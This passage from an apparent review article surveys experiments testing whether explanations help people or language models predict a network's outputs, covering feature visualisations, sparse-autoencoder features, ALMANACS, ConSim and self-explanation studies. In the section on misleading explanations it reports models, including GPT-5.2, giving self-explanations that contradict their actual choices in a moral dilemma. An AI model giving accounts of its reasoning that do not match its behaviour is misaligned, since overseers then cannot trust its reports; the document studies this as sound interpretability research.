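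Averages can hide these differences. An average gain of 10 points might mean that everyone improved slightly, or that a fifth of the readers went from guessing to perfect prediction and the others learned nothing. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, worse heatmaps reduced the number of people who predicted well, rather than slightly lowering everyone's accuracy. Some of those who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used, as did some of Popowski and colleagues' participants.

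## Experiments in which people predict a single unit's response

An explanation of a single unit needs a different kind of test, because a unit's activation is a number on an arbitrary scale, not an output that participants could name. Few people could say whether a photograph will produce an activation of 3 or 5. Experimenters therefore borrowed the two-alternative forced-choice task from psychology. Participants see an explanation of one unit and two new images, and choose the image they think activates the unit more. Running the network on both images gives the correct answer, and guessing is right half the time. Because participants must pick one image, their scores cannot be affected by a general tendency to say yes, which may have made Kim and colleagues' results harder to interpret.

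### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used this task on the middle layers of Inception-V1. Each unit responds to one pattern wherever it appears in the image, and the researchers averaged its responses over all positions. Participants saw nine reference images that excite the unit most and nine that excite it least. Two new photographs appeared between these sets, one that excites the unit strongly and one that excites it weakly.

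The reference images were either feature visualisations or photographs. The researchers had included the photographs only as a simple baseline. The ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time (± 4 points) with visualisations and 92% of the time (± 2 points) with photographs. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. People who saw no reference images scored close to 50%, so nearly all of the accuracy above that level came from the explanations.

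In a second experiment with 23 people, photographs again led to more accurate predictions than visualisations, and experts did no better than lay participants. When people saw only one strongly activating image, they were right 73% of the time with a photograph and about 64% with a visualisation. With all 18 images, the scores were 91% and 72%. The 72% is ten points lower than in the first experiment, so the exact score for visualisations deserves little weight.

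Photographs had an advantage over visualisations because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a unit responds to natural images, which is a fair answer if the aim is to predict behaviour. Their result also fits Geirhos and colleagues' later finding that Inception-V1 processes visualisations and photographs differently in most of its layers.

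### Covering part of a photograph

Someone can pass this test without knowing what the unit responds to, by noticing something that tends to appear with it. Suppose a unit responds to dogs' eyes, and the photographs that excite it most all show dogs. If the correct answer also shows a dog and the other photograph shows a bridge, a participant who thinks the unit detects fur, or the grass that dogs stand on, will still pick the dog.

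If an experimenter covers just the dog's eyes, only someone who knows that the eyes matter will expect the activation to drop sharply. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) based a test on this idea in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly excites a unit and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered. One copy had the square where it lowered the activation most, and the other had it where it left the activation highest. Participants had to say which copy excited the unit more.

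The two copies are counterfactual inputs, so participants have to predict the effect of a change. Feature visualisations should be especially useful here. If the unit responds only to a dog's eyes, the algorithm need not draw the rest of the dog, whereas photographs nearly always show both.

Fifty people in each of five groups took the test online. Those who saw visualisations were right 67% of the time (the paper's abstract says 68%), against 60% for those who saw no reference images. Judging by the error bars, the gain was 7 points, give or take about 5. The other three groups saw photographs, a mixture of photographs and visualisations, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. They did as well as the group that saw visualisations, each scoring 66% or 67%.

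Much of this accuracy did not depend on knowing anything about the unit. A rule that always chose the copy with the main object less covered would have scored 63%, as would a rule that always chose the copy whose square hid the plainer part of the picture. The people with visualisations scored about 4 points higher.

Lack of effort doesn't seem to be the reason, because the study's two lead authors, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants. The difficulty of the questions may explain more. In some pairs, the two copies excited the unit almost equally, and people tended to do better when the difference was larger. A square of fixed size is also imprecise, since one that covers a dog's eyes covers much of its face too.

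### Better visualisations

Visualisations might have helped so little because they were poor pictures. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, developed a method called MACO to improve them. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength (its magnitude) and a position (its phase). Older methods adjust both, and in large modern networks they produce too much fine, noisy detail. MACO fixes the magnitudes r at their average over real photographs and adjusts only the phases φ:

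φ* = argmax_φ E_τ [ a( τ( F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ}) ) ) ]

Here F⁻¹ turns the waves back into an image, τ is a random crop with some added noise, and a is the activation of the chosen unit. Averaging over many crops prevents the method from producing an image that strongly activates the unit only when every pixel is exactly in place.

The researchers recruited 191 people for an occlusion test and excluded 17 who did significantly worse than guessing, leaving 174 for analysis. One group saw no visualisations, one saw older visualisations, and two saw MACO's. For one of the MACO groups, a mask faded out the unimportant parts. Each person answered 57 questions about three networks.

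The odds of a correct answer were 2.0 times higher with masked MACO images than with no images, and 2.5 times higher with unmasked ones. A person who is right 60% of the time without help would be right about 75% of the time with masked images and 79% with unmasked ones. The older visualisations gave no significant gain. Of the three networks, the vision transformer, the most recent design, was the hardest to predict.

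These gains are larger than the one in the 2021 test, but the units were easier to predict. All of them were in the output layer, where each unit stands for a class, such as broccoli or llama. A participant who recognises broccoli in a visualisation can then look for broccoli. The study also doesn't show that MACO's images are better than photographs, because it had no group that saw photographs, which had matched or beaten visualisations in both earlier studies.

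In a pilot with 42 people, participants without any visualisations were right 83% of the time when the squares were placed as in the 2021 study. One square often fell on the background, which made the answer obvious, so Fel and colleagues moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object.

### Larger networks

A larger network might be easier to explain unit by unit, because each property could have its own unit. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this with the two-photograph task. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks, and kept 76,000 after quality checks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

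People scored about 80% on every network when given photographs as references. None of the networks was easier to predict than Inception-V1, the oldest of the nine, and the newest designs were slightly harder. More accurate networks were no easier to predict with photographs, and may have been harder to predict with visualisations. The study did not include the largest vision models, which have billions of parameters.

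Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units of Inception-V1 this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the human participants with a computed measure of how alike two images look. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports that the measure's scores correlate with people's. The measured differences between networks came mainly from a minority of units that are very hard to interpret.

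If a similarity measure does the task roughly as well as people, people may also be matching pictures without forming any idea of what the unit detects. Matching is enough to choose between two photographs, but it may not help people predict the unit's response to a partly covered one.

### Ordinary photographs

The test photographs in these studies came from the two ends of each unit's activation range, which made the task as easy as possible. Borowski and colleagues chose such images to estimate the most that visualisations could help, and warned that people might do worse on less extreme ones.

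Zimmermann and colleagues' 2023 study confirmed that people predict a unit's response less accurately when the test images are less extreme. It tested two networks, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on a much larger set of images. The researchers kept the same reference images but took the test photographs from around the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. A photograph at the 99th percentile still excites the unit more than 99% of photographs do. Even there, accuracy fell sharply, and with visualisations it fell almost to 50%. It fell further at the lower percentiles. Units that were easy to predict on the most extreme images were not reliably easy to predict on less extreme ones.

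Photographs that excite the unit only moderately might do so for a different reason, which would make the reference images irrelevant to them. The researchers checked whether the activations formed separate clusters and found a single peak that tapers off smoothly. This doesn't rule out a different reason, because a unit that responds strongly to dogs and moderately to cars could also produce a single peak. In that case, though, the reference images are an incomplete explanation of the unit, and a reader who relies on them will wrongly predict its response to cars.

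Most photographs shown to a network do not push a given unit to either extreme of its range. Scores of 80% or 90% in the easy version are therefore weak evidence of how well people could predict a unit's response to a random photograph.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

These experiments all tested people on single units of the network. Two studies from 2026 instead tested people on features that sparse autoencoders found in image networks.

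Before testing the features, Colin and colleagues examined the two-photograph task itself. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the unit's range, which should reveal almost nothing about what activates it. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They could apparently work out what the unit does not respond to and eliminate one of the photographs.

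This changes a comparison from the 2023 study, where ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Measured from the new baselines, ResNet-50 gains about 23 points and ViT-B/32 about 26, so the order reverses. Whether elimination is a flaw depends on the purpose of the test. A person who can rule out a photograph has predicted correctly, even without knowing what the feature represents.

In their main experiment, Colin and colleagues asked participants to click on the place in a new photograph where they expected a feature to respond, instead of choosing between two photographs. Participants first saw nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, heatmaps showing where it responds in each, and a MACO visualisation. In a separate task, people described the feature in words and rated their confidence. The analysis covered 377 people and about 13,400 answers.

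To score a click, the researchers found the share p of the heatmap's pixels with a value no higher than the one clicked. They compared it with p_μ, the same share for the heatmap's average value:

score = 0.5 · p / p_μ, if p < p_μ

score = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ), otherwise

If p_μ is 0.7, a click at p = 0.94 scores 0.9 and a click at p = 0.35 scores 0.25. The table multiplies the scores by 100.

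| Network | Training | Click score | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images without labels | 71 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images without labels | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 3.38 |

The four networks trained without labels or with text are *foundation models*, meant for reuse in many tasks. All four scored below ViT-B, the network of the same size trained on labelled images. DINOv2 had the lowest click score, yet participants were most confident about it, another case of people overestimating how well they understand an explanation. Networks whose features respond in small, well-defined regions tended to score higher (ρ = 0.91), but this correlation is based on only six networks.

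Colin and colleagues treat a score of 0.5 as chance, but under the formula, random clicks average 0.75 − 0.5·p_μ, which is 0.40 when p_μ is 0.7. Neither number accounts for where people would click without an explanation. Many would click on the main object, which the 2021 occlusion test suggests is often a good guess. So a score of 86 doesn't measure how much the explanation helped.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, ran a much smaller survey with a task closer to ordinary forecasting. Sixteen people saw images that activate a feature, described what the images had in common, and then predicted how strongly the feature would respond to parts of other images. The survey covered only two features, one for branches and one for water.

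Most participants named both features correctly, yet their predictions were only moderately accurate. The average correlation between predicted and real activations was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. Six of the 20 test images did not activate the feature, and only seven of the 16 participants recognised all or nearly all of these. Those seven had written more detailed descriptions than the others. Because the experiment covered only two features and 16 people, it is at most a hint that a correct name for a feature can be too vague to help people predict when the feature is active.

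### From the unit to the output

People who can predict a unit's response may still be unable to predict the network's output. Suppose a network outputs "wolf" when 2a + 3b is more than 10 and "husky" otherwise, where a and b are the responses of two units. The first unit responds to snow, and nobody has explained the second. Someone who correctly predicts that a will be 4 still can't predict the output, because the total is 8 ("husky") if b is 0 and 11 ("wolf") if b is 1.

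Real networks have far more unexplained parts. In Colin and colleagues' autoencoders, 38 features are active in each of an image's 196 or 256 patches, and participants were asked about one feature at a time. The researchers chose features that contributed most to the network's label for some image, but participants never had to predict a label. In the MACO study, the units were the class scores, but even a person who can tell that a square will lower the score for "broccoli" doesn't know whether another class will then score higher.

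A feature with a clear meaning might also have little effect on the output. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that photographs that all show the same thing may not establish whether a feature affects what the network does later. In a forced-choice test, a participant could predict such a feature's responses perfectly without learning anything about the network's answers.

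## Experiments in which language models stand in for people

Testing explanations on people takes a lot of time. In one study described below, ten people worked 40 hours each to answer 1,848 prompts, or about 13 minutes per prompt. Researchers who want to compare many explanation methods on several networks need far more forecasts, so they often use a language model as the predictor. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran 24,560 variants of their test with GPT-4o-mini for about $7. Each variant had 20 forecasts, for a total of roughly 490,000, whereas Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 from their students.

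Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, add that developers cannot tune an explanation method automatically if people have to test every version, and that people could not evaluate an explanation of every unit in a large network.

### What the predictor sees

The procedure copies the tests on people. In the forward version, the prompt contains:

1. a description of the task and the possible outputs;
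2. some example inputs with the explained model's outputs;
3. explanations, either of single examples or of the model's behaviour in general;
4. a new input, for which the predictor must forecast the explained model's output.

A second prompt is the same except that it leaves out the explanations. The experimenter measures the simulatability gain by comparing the predictor's performance with the two prompts on the same new inputs. As in the tests on people, the experimenter does not give the predictor the explained model's output on the new input or any explanation of that output. The predictor also cannot run the explained model.

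In the counterfactual version, both prompts contain the original input, the explained model's answer and the altered input, and only one contains the explanation.

Unlike a person, a language model can't improve through practice between the two rounds, because it doesn't remember the first prompt when it answers the second.

### Questions without a right answer

The ALMANACS test consists of yes-or-no questions with no agreed answer. If the questions were about calculus and the explained model usually got them right, a calculus lesson would help a predictor forecast the model's answers, even though the lesson contained nothing about the model. Mills and colleagues therefore chose 12 topics related to AI safety on which models differ, such as moral dilemmas, hiring decisions, harmful requests and sycophancy.

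Each topic has 15 templates. A template is a short scenario with five gaps and 15 possible phrases for each gap, so it can produce about 759,000 questions. GPT-4 wrote several hundred templates per topic, and the researchers kept the ones on which it was hardest to generalise from some questions to others. They drew 500 training questions and 50 test questions from each template.

The training questions use only some of the phrases. The test questions include new combinations of these phrases and phrases that never occur in training. Mills and colleagues introduced this distribution shift because a predictor can forecast answers to familiar questions by interpolating between answers it has seen, without learning anything about how the model produces its answers.

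The explained models were flan-alpaca-gpt4-xl, with 3 billion parameters, and vicuna-7b, with 7 billion. The predictor, GPT-4, saw the ten training questions most similar to the test question, along with the explained model's probability of answering "yes" to each. It then forecast that probability for the test question. Four kinds of explanation could accompany the examples:

- **Counterfactual:** the most similar training question on which the model's probability of "yes" differed by more than 0.2.
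- **Rationalisation:** the model's own step-by-step account of why it gave its answer.
- **Attention:** the 25 words or word pieces that received the most weight in the model's last layer.
- **Integrated gradients:** the 25 words or word pieces with the largest attribution scores.

If y is the model's probability of "yes" and ỹ is the forecast, the error (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average over test questions of

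y ln(y/ỹ) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − ỹ))

A perfect forecast has an error of 0. Someone who forecasts 50% when the true probability is 72% has an error of about 0.10.

| Forecast based on | Error, flan-alpaca | Error, vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the training answers | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Logistic regression | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4, no explanations | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4, counterfactual | 0.09 | 0.08 |
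| GPT-4, rationalisation | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4, attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4, integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

No explanation method reliably improved GPT-4's predictions. The best result was for flan-alpaca on sycophancy, where counterfactuals reduced the error from 0.19 to 0.15. The worst was for vicuna on situational awareness, where the model's rationalisations raised the error from 0.12 to 0.27. That topic accounts for most of the difference between vicuna's average error with rationalisations and its average error without explanations. With 12 topics, two models and four methods, a few large differences in either direction could be luck.

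Mills and colleagues then checked whether GPT-4 can use an explanation at all. They replaced the explained model with their own formula, which turned each of the five phrases into a number and converted the weighted sum of these numbers into a probability of "yes". Without explanations, GPT-4's error was 0.54, worse than the 0.41 from always forecasting the training average. A rough description of how much each gap mattered, and which phrases pushed the answer towards "yes" or "no", reduced the error to 0.30. The exact weights, with the numbers for the training phrases, reduced it to 0.16.

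GPT-4 could therefore read a good explanation and apply it to new phrases. But it had much more to learn about the formula than about the real models, on which its error was already 0.10 or less. The check doesn't show that GPT-4 would benefit from an explanation with a modest amount of information about a real model.

The ten people who worked 40 hours each did the same task as GPT-4, with the same ten examples per question, on five topics for flan-alpaca. Across all five topics, no explanation method clearly helped either the people or GPT-4. This agreement is only weak evidence that GPT-4 can replace people, because the two tests would also agree if both were too insensitive to detect a gain. The results differed on hiring decisions, where rationalisations and highlighted words helped people, but GPT-4 did as well without them.

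GPT-4 also forecast better than the people on nearly every topic. Mills and colleagues suggest that it can learn more from the examples, which would make their test more likely to miss a helpful explanation than to rate a useless one as helpful.

### Ranking explanations made of features

ConSim tests explanations built from a network's internal features, which the paper calls concepts. The explained models classify short texts. One, for example, guesses a person's profession from a biography. Poché and colleagues built each explanation in three steps:

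1. They split the activations in the model's second-to-last layer into features, using a sparse autoencoder or one of four older mathematical methods.
2. They described each feature by the five words that activated it most strongly. Alternatively, they chose a label for it from a list that OpenAI's o1 had written.
3. They scored how important each feature was to the output by multiplying its activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation.

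The explanations given to the predictor listed only the important features, for instance that a certain group of medical words counted strongly towards "surgeon". The predictor received 20 texts with the model's labels and predicted the model's labels for 20 others. The model had misclassified half of the texts, as in Hase and Bansal's test.

The researchers ranked the methods by counting how often each one beat each of the others under the same conditions. With GPT-4o-mini as the predictor, non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) came first, and sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis (ICA) tied for second. PCA and SVD ranked below giving no explanation. Lists of words did better than o1's labels.

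Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro produced nearly the same ranking, so the result doesn't depend on one particular language model. But the paper acknowledges that it has no proof that people would rank the methods in the same order.

A ranking also doesn't show how large the differences are. When the prompt contained the real class names, Poché and colleagues found no detectable difference between prompts with and without explanations. They suspected that GPT-4o-mini was classifying the texts itself and ignoring the explanations, so they also ran the test with anonymous names, such as "Class_0" in place of "surgeon". With those names, the explanations clearly helped.

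### When the predictor does the task itself

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, a replication by a team that included two of the people behind ConSim, found a fault in each version of the test. It used six datasets and new models to be explained, with Qwen-3.5-9B as the main predictor. The broad ranking held up, with sparse autoencoders, ICA and a variant of NMF above the no-explanation baseline and PCA and SVD near the bottom. But the differences were small. In the version with real class names, sparse autoencoders ranked first and beat every other method in 60% to 66% of comparisons, with an average lead of only 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points.

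The first fault is in the version with real class names. In the replication, predictors given only the task description and class names, with no explanations or examples of the explained model's behaviour, still scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

A predictor that always gave the true label would score only 0.5, because the explained model is wrong on half of the texts. To reach 0.7 on 100 texts, a predictor must also make at least 20 of the model's 50 errors. It can't have learned these errors from the prompt. More likely, the same texts mislead both models. If a surgeon's biography mostly describes work at a clinic, both may label it "physician".

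A predictor that classifies text accurately can still fail to predict a model whose errors it doesn't share. On film reviews from the website IMDB, all four predictors gave the true label more than 90% of the time without explanations or examples. They matched the explained model only about half the time, no better than chance, because the model was wrong on half of the reviews.

Adding examples or explanations changed few answers. Across all prompts, any two versions led to the same answer 77% to 90% of the time. Feature explanations generally raised the scores of three predictors by one to three points, but the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, forecast less accurately with most kinds of explanation than without. Explicitly telling Qwen-3.5-9B to reproduce another classifier's answers, even when it disagreed with them, generally lowered its scores.

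The content of the explanation also seemed to matter little. For the class "dentist", the sparse autoencoder's main feature had the description "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", while SVD's main feature was about scholarship and professors and counted against the class. The first description is more informative, but both methods averaged 0.712 on the three professions in that test (dentist, physician and surgeon).

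Most of the 0.712 score comes from what the predictor already knew about professions, so the score alone overstates how much the explanations help. Subtracting the score without explanations corrects for this, but it doesn't show why the remaining gain is small. The explanations may contain little information, or classifying the text directly may be easier for the predictor.

Explanations helped more on a dataset of emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance. This fits the idea that when a task is easy, predictors solve it themselves instead of imitating the classifier. The replication's predictors had no more than 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step. A stronger model might be better at following the instruction to imitate the classifier.

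### When the explanation gives away the labels

Anonymous class names were supposed to stop the predictor from solving the task itself. If the classes are called only "Class_0", "Class_1" and "Class_2", the predictor has to learn from the examples and explanations which texts belong to which class.

The replication added a baseline in which every feature is just the name of a class, to test whether an explanation could score well without describing the model. For a text that the model labelled "surgeon", the explanation is that the feature "surgeon" was important. With real class names, this baseline was only 0.2 points better than no explanation, a difference that could easily be chance.

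When the class names were anonymous, the baseline beat every real explanation method. On average, it scored 2.2 points higher than sparse autoencoders and 13.8 points higher than no explanation. The predictor could learn from the baseline that "Class_0" meant "surgeon" and then classify the new texts itself, as it had done when the names were visible. This raises the score even though the baseline contains no information about how the model chooses between classes.

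This also makes ConSim's original result for anonymous names harder to interpret. A feature described as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" reveals which class is "dentist" almost as clearly as the word itself, so some of the gain from real explanations may have come from revealing the names. Hiding the class names inside the explanations wouldn't prevent this, because synonyms and related words would still reveal them.

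The replication recommends five changes:

- Include more of the explained model's errors, so that giving the true label earns a lower score.
- Always include a baseline that only reveals the labels, and don't credit an explanation that fails to beat it.
- Use several predictors, preferably strong ones, and report the results for each.
- Repeat the test with enough random samples, and report the size of each gain as well as its statistical significance.
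- Choose new or difficult tasks that the predictor can't solve from what it learned in training.

The design of ALMANACS already matched some of this advice, because its questions had no true answers that a predictor could use instead of the explanation. But GPT-4 could still guess what a typical language model would answer, so the habits that models share remained a problem.

### Self-explanations from recent models

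Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, report larger gains. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, ranging from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a yes-or-no question about a person or situation and explained its answer in words. The questions came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, diabetes, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas.

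The researchers took counterfactual inputs from the same datasets instead of writing them, because invented inputs may describe patients who couldn't exist. For a 45-year-old male patient with normal blood pressure, the counterfactual might be another patient whose record differs in age and cholesterol. The two records never differed in more than two respects, because an input that differs too much tests what the predictor knows about the world rather than whether the explanation is useful.

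Five language models made the forecasts for 7,000 pairs of inputs. Mayne and colleagues express the gain as a share of the largest possible improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

For Gemma 3 4B, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 81.2%. This gain of 10.8 points out of a possible 29.6 (36.5%) was the largest of the 18. The smallest was 3.8 points (11.0% of the possible improvement), for Qwen 3 0.6B. Larger models gave more useful explanations within the Qwen family, but size made no clear difference among the proprietary models.

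Gains varied more between datasets than between most models. The average normalised gain was 42.8% on the diabetes dataset and 6.0% on the moral dilemmas dataset. On the moral dilemmas, explanations from some of the smaller models made forecasts worse, with a normalised gain of −30.4% for Gemma 3 12B.

### Misleading explanations

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading when it leads all five predictors to the wrong forecast. Explanations were highly misleading in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. Most of the larger models had rates between 6% and 9%.

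In one case given to GPT-5.2, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers on both sides it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it swerved and killed the men, though a reader of its explanation would expect it to continue. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar misleading explanation for the same dilemma.

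Some prediction errors may have nothing to do with the explanation, because no one can always predict a model that answers the same question differently from one run to the next. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly to find out how well someone could predict them by always giving the model's most common answer. For Qwen3-32B, this strategy would have had a normalised gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% with the explanations. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Random variation therefore explains less than half of the shortfall.

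### How much of the gain is about the model itself

An explanation might help with prediction because it describes how the explained model reaches its answers, or just because it gives sensible reasons for the answer. To separate these possibilities, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

The replacements worked almost as well. For the GPT-5 family, the normalised gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. For Gemma 3, the figures were 35.0% and 33.2%. Across the five families, the gain was 1.7 to 4.3 points higher with a model's own explanations, and the replacements kept 88% to 95% of the gain.

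The paper emphasises the advantage, which it attributes to models' privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is consistent, even for the Gemma models, which have no separate reasoning text to draw on. But judging by the size of the two numbers, most of what helped the predictors was available from any capable model that could give reasons for the same answer. This matters for the argument that explanations correct expectations.

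Without explanations, the predictors too often forecast that the model would change its answer. Explanations reduced these false alarms, which suggests one way such reasons could help.

| Predictor | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | False alarms without | False alarms with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 38.8% | 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 35.4% | 18.2% |
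| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 29.9% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 21.0% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 17.2% | 11.8% |

A false alarm here means predicting a change when the explained model gave the same answer to both inputs. An explanation that gives several reasons for the first answer may simply make the predictor more likely to expect that answer again. Mayne and colleagues say that their conclusions also hold with an alternative baseline, so this effect probably doesn't account for the whole gain.

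The two strongest predictors gained about 5 points and the other three about 11 or 12. The stronger ones had fewer errors left for explanations to correct. The same explanation can therefore look more or less useful depending on which language model makes the predictions.

### Attributions against written reasoning

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared self-explanations with feature attributions turned into sentences. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about short passages from Wikipedia. Some questions had no answer in the passage, and a model could reply that there was none. The predictor, GPT-5-mini, saw a question, the model's answer and sometimes an explanation of that answer, then predicted the model's answer to a second question about the same passage. There were 1,204 such pairs of questions.

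The attributions came from a method that changes parts of the passage and records how the answer changes. Hong and Roth put the most influential parts into fixed phrases, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". They also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the same information more fluently. The self-explanations were either a short justification after the answer or step-by-step reasoning before it. The table gives the gain in percentage points. A forecast counted as correct only if it exactly matched the model's answer, apart from minor differences in form.

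| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| That sentence and its most influential words | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Most influential words only | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Attribution rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Justification after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

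The words alone were nearly useless, probably because a word or two doesn't show what information the model used from the passage. Fluent rewriting didn't help either. Step-by-step reasoning helped by far the most, and remained the best when DeepSeek-R1 made the forecasts for Llama instead of GPT-5-mini.

The reasoning could help by supplying a fact about the passage that was relevant to the second question. In one example, that question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. GPT-5-mini had forecast a founding date, but it correctly forecast "no answer" after reading the model's reasoning, which noted that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine.

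Such facts help predict the answers of any model that reads the same passage. Hong and Roth checked this by giving GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and asking it to forecast another model's answers. Llama's reasoning improved forecasts of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and forecasts of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. They conclude that the reasoning helps mainly because it contains information about the task, and less because it contains information specific to the model. This agrees with the result of Mayne and colleagues' replacement test.

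They also trained small models to imitate the explained models' answers, with or without the explanations as extra training material. Only step-by-step reasoning consistently improved the imitation. Attributions that had helped GPT-5-mini did not consistently improve it, so the usefulness of an attribution depended on how the test used it.

### Why people may gain less

These gains are much larger than the two points that people gained from GPT-4's explanations. In that study, people and language models gave the same forecast only about 60% of the time. None of the experiments described here tested why the gains differ, so the possible reasons below are inferences.

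The type of question may matter more than the type of predictor. Mayne and colleagues used records with a few fields, and an explanation that names age as the reason for an answer is easy to apply to a patient of a different age. People also gained more from explanations on this kind of data. Hase and Bansal's students gained about as much from LIME on the income data as language models gained from self-explanations. GPT-4's explanations for everyday questions, such as the one about bowling pins, were harder to apply to the altered versions.

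People and language models may also start with different errors. Mayne and colleagues' predictors expected too many changes of answer, and the explanations corrected this. In the GPT-4 study, people often assumed that the model would repeat its answer. Explanations that make a predictor more likely to expect the same answer can't help people who already expect it.

Memory and attention could also explain some of the difference. Hase and Bansal's students had trouble remembering the explained examples, whereas a language model can use everything in its prompt at once. But the replication of ConSim shows that language models don't always use what they are given.

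Like people, language models sometimes gain nothing from explanations. In ALMANACS, explanations didn't help GPT-4 predict a model's answers, but GPT-4 had already seen ten of that model's answers to similar questions. Mayne and colleagues' predictors had seen only one answer, so an explanation could add much more. The models explained in ALMANACS were also small ones from 2023, and the smallest of the Qwen 3 models gave the least useful self-explanations.

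### What these forecasts can show about people

When a language model forecasts better with an explanation than without it, the explanation contains information that a reader could use. To show that this information is about the explained model, experimenters have to compare the explanation with alternatives that don't describe that model, such as a list of class names or an explanation by another model. Self-explanations have a small but consistent advantage in these comparisons.

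The size of the gain is a poor measure of how much information an explanation contains. In Hong and Roth's experiment, one explanation gave the most influential sentence, and another gave that sentence and its most influential words. The second helped GPT-5-mini about half as much as the first when it predicted Llama's behavior. A gain may be small or absent because the predictor failed to use the information or already had it.

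That last possibility is a particular problem when researchers want to know about human expectations, because a language model that shares the explained model's mistakes may predict them without an explanation when a person would not. Suppose that a language model has to forecast whether a chatbot will recommend walking or driving to the car wash. If the language model also favours walking, it may correctly forecast "walk" without any explanation. An explanation that the chatbot's answer depends on the distance would then not improve its forecast, but the same explanation could correct the expectation of a person who thinks that driving is the obvious answer.

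These experiments also do not measure how an explanation changes a person's confidence, which rose far more than accuracy in the GPT-4 study. ALMANACS scores the probabilities that GPT-4 outputs, but these reflect GPT-4's confidence, and a person might react to the same text quite differently.

Poché et al. and Mills et al. both recommend using language models to supplement human tests rather than replace them. Developers can use the models to find the most promising explanations among thousands, then test those on people. This screening will miss some useful explanations, like the ones that helped people but not GPT-4 to forecast hiring decisions.

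## Automated tests of whether a description predicts when a feature is active

A feature description such as "mentions of short walking distances" is a hypothesis about which inputs activate the feature. If it is right, the feature will activate on "a five-minute stroll" but not on a recipe. Researchers can test this in much the same way as they tested people on image units, by giving a predictor the description and asking which new inputs activate the feature. An autoencoder can have a million features, so the predictor is nearly always a language model, called the judge.

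Some of these tests are much harder to pass than others. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and sorts the evidence for a description into three grades. Evidence is weak if it consists only of selected inputs that activate the feature. It is moderate if the description predicts the feature's response to unseen inputs, both those that activate it and those that don't. It is stronger if it includes *hard negatives*, which are inputs that resemble the activating ones but leave the feature inactive, and shows that the description distinguishes the feature from similar features.

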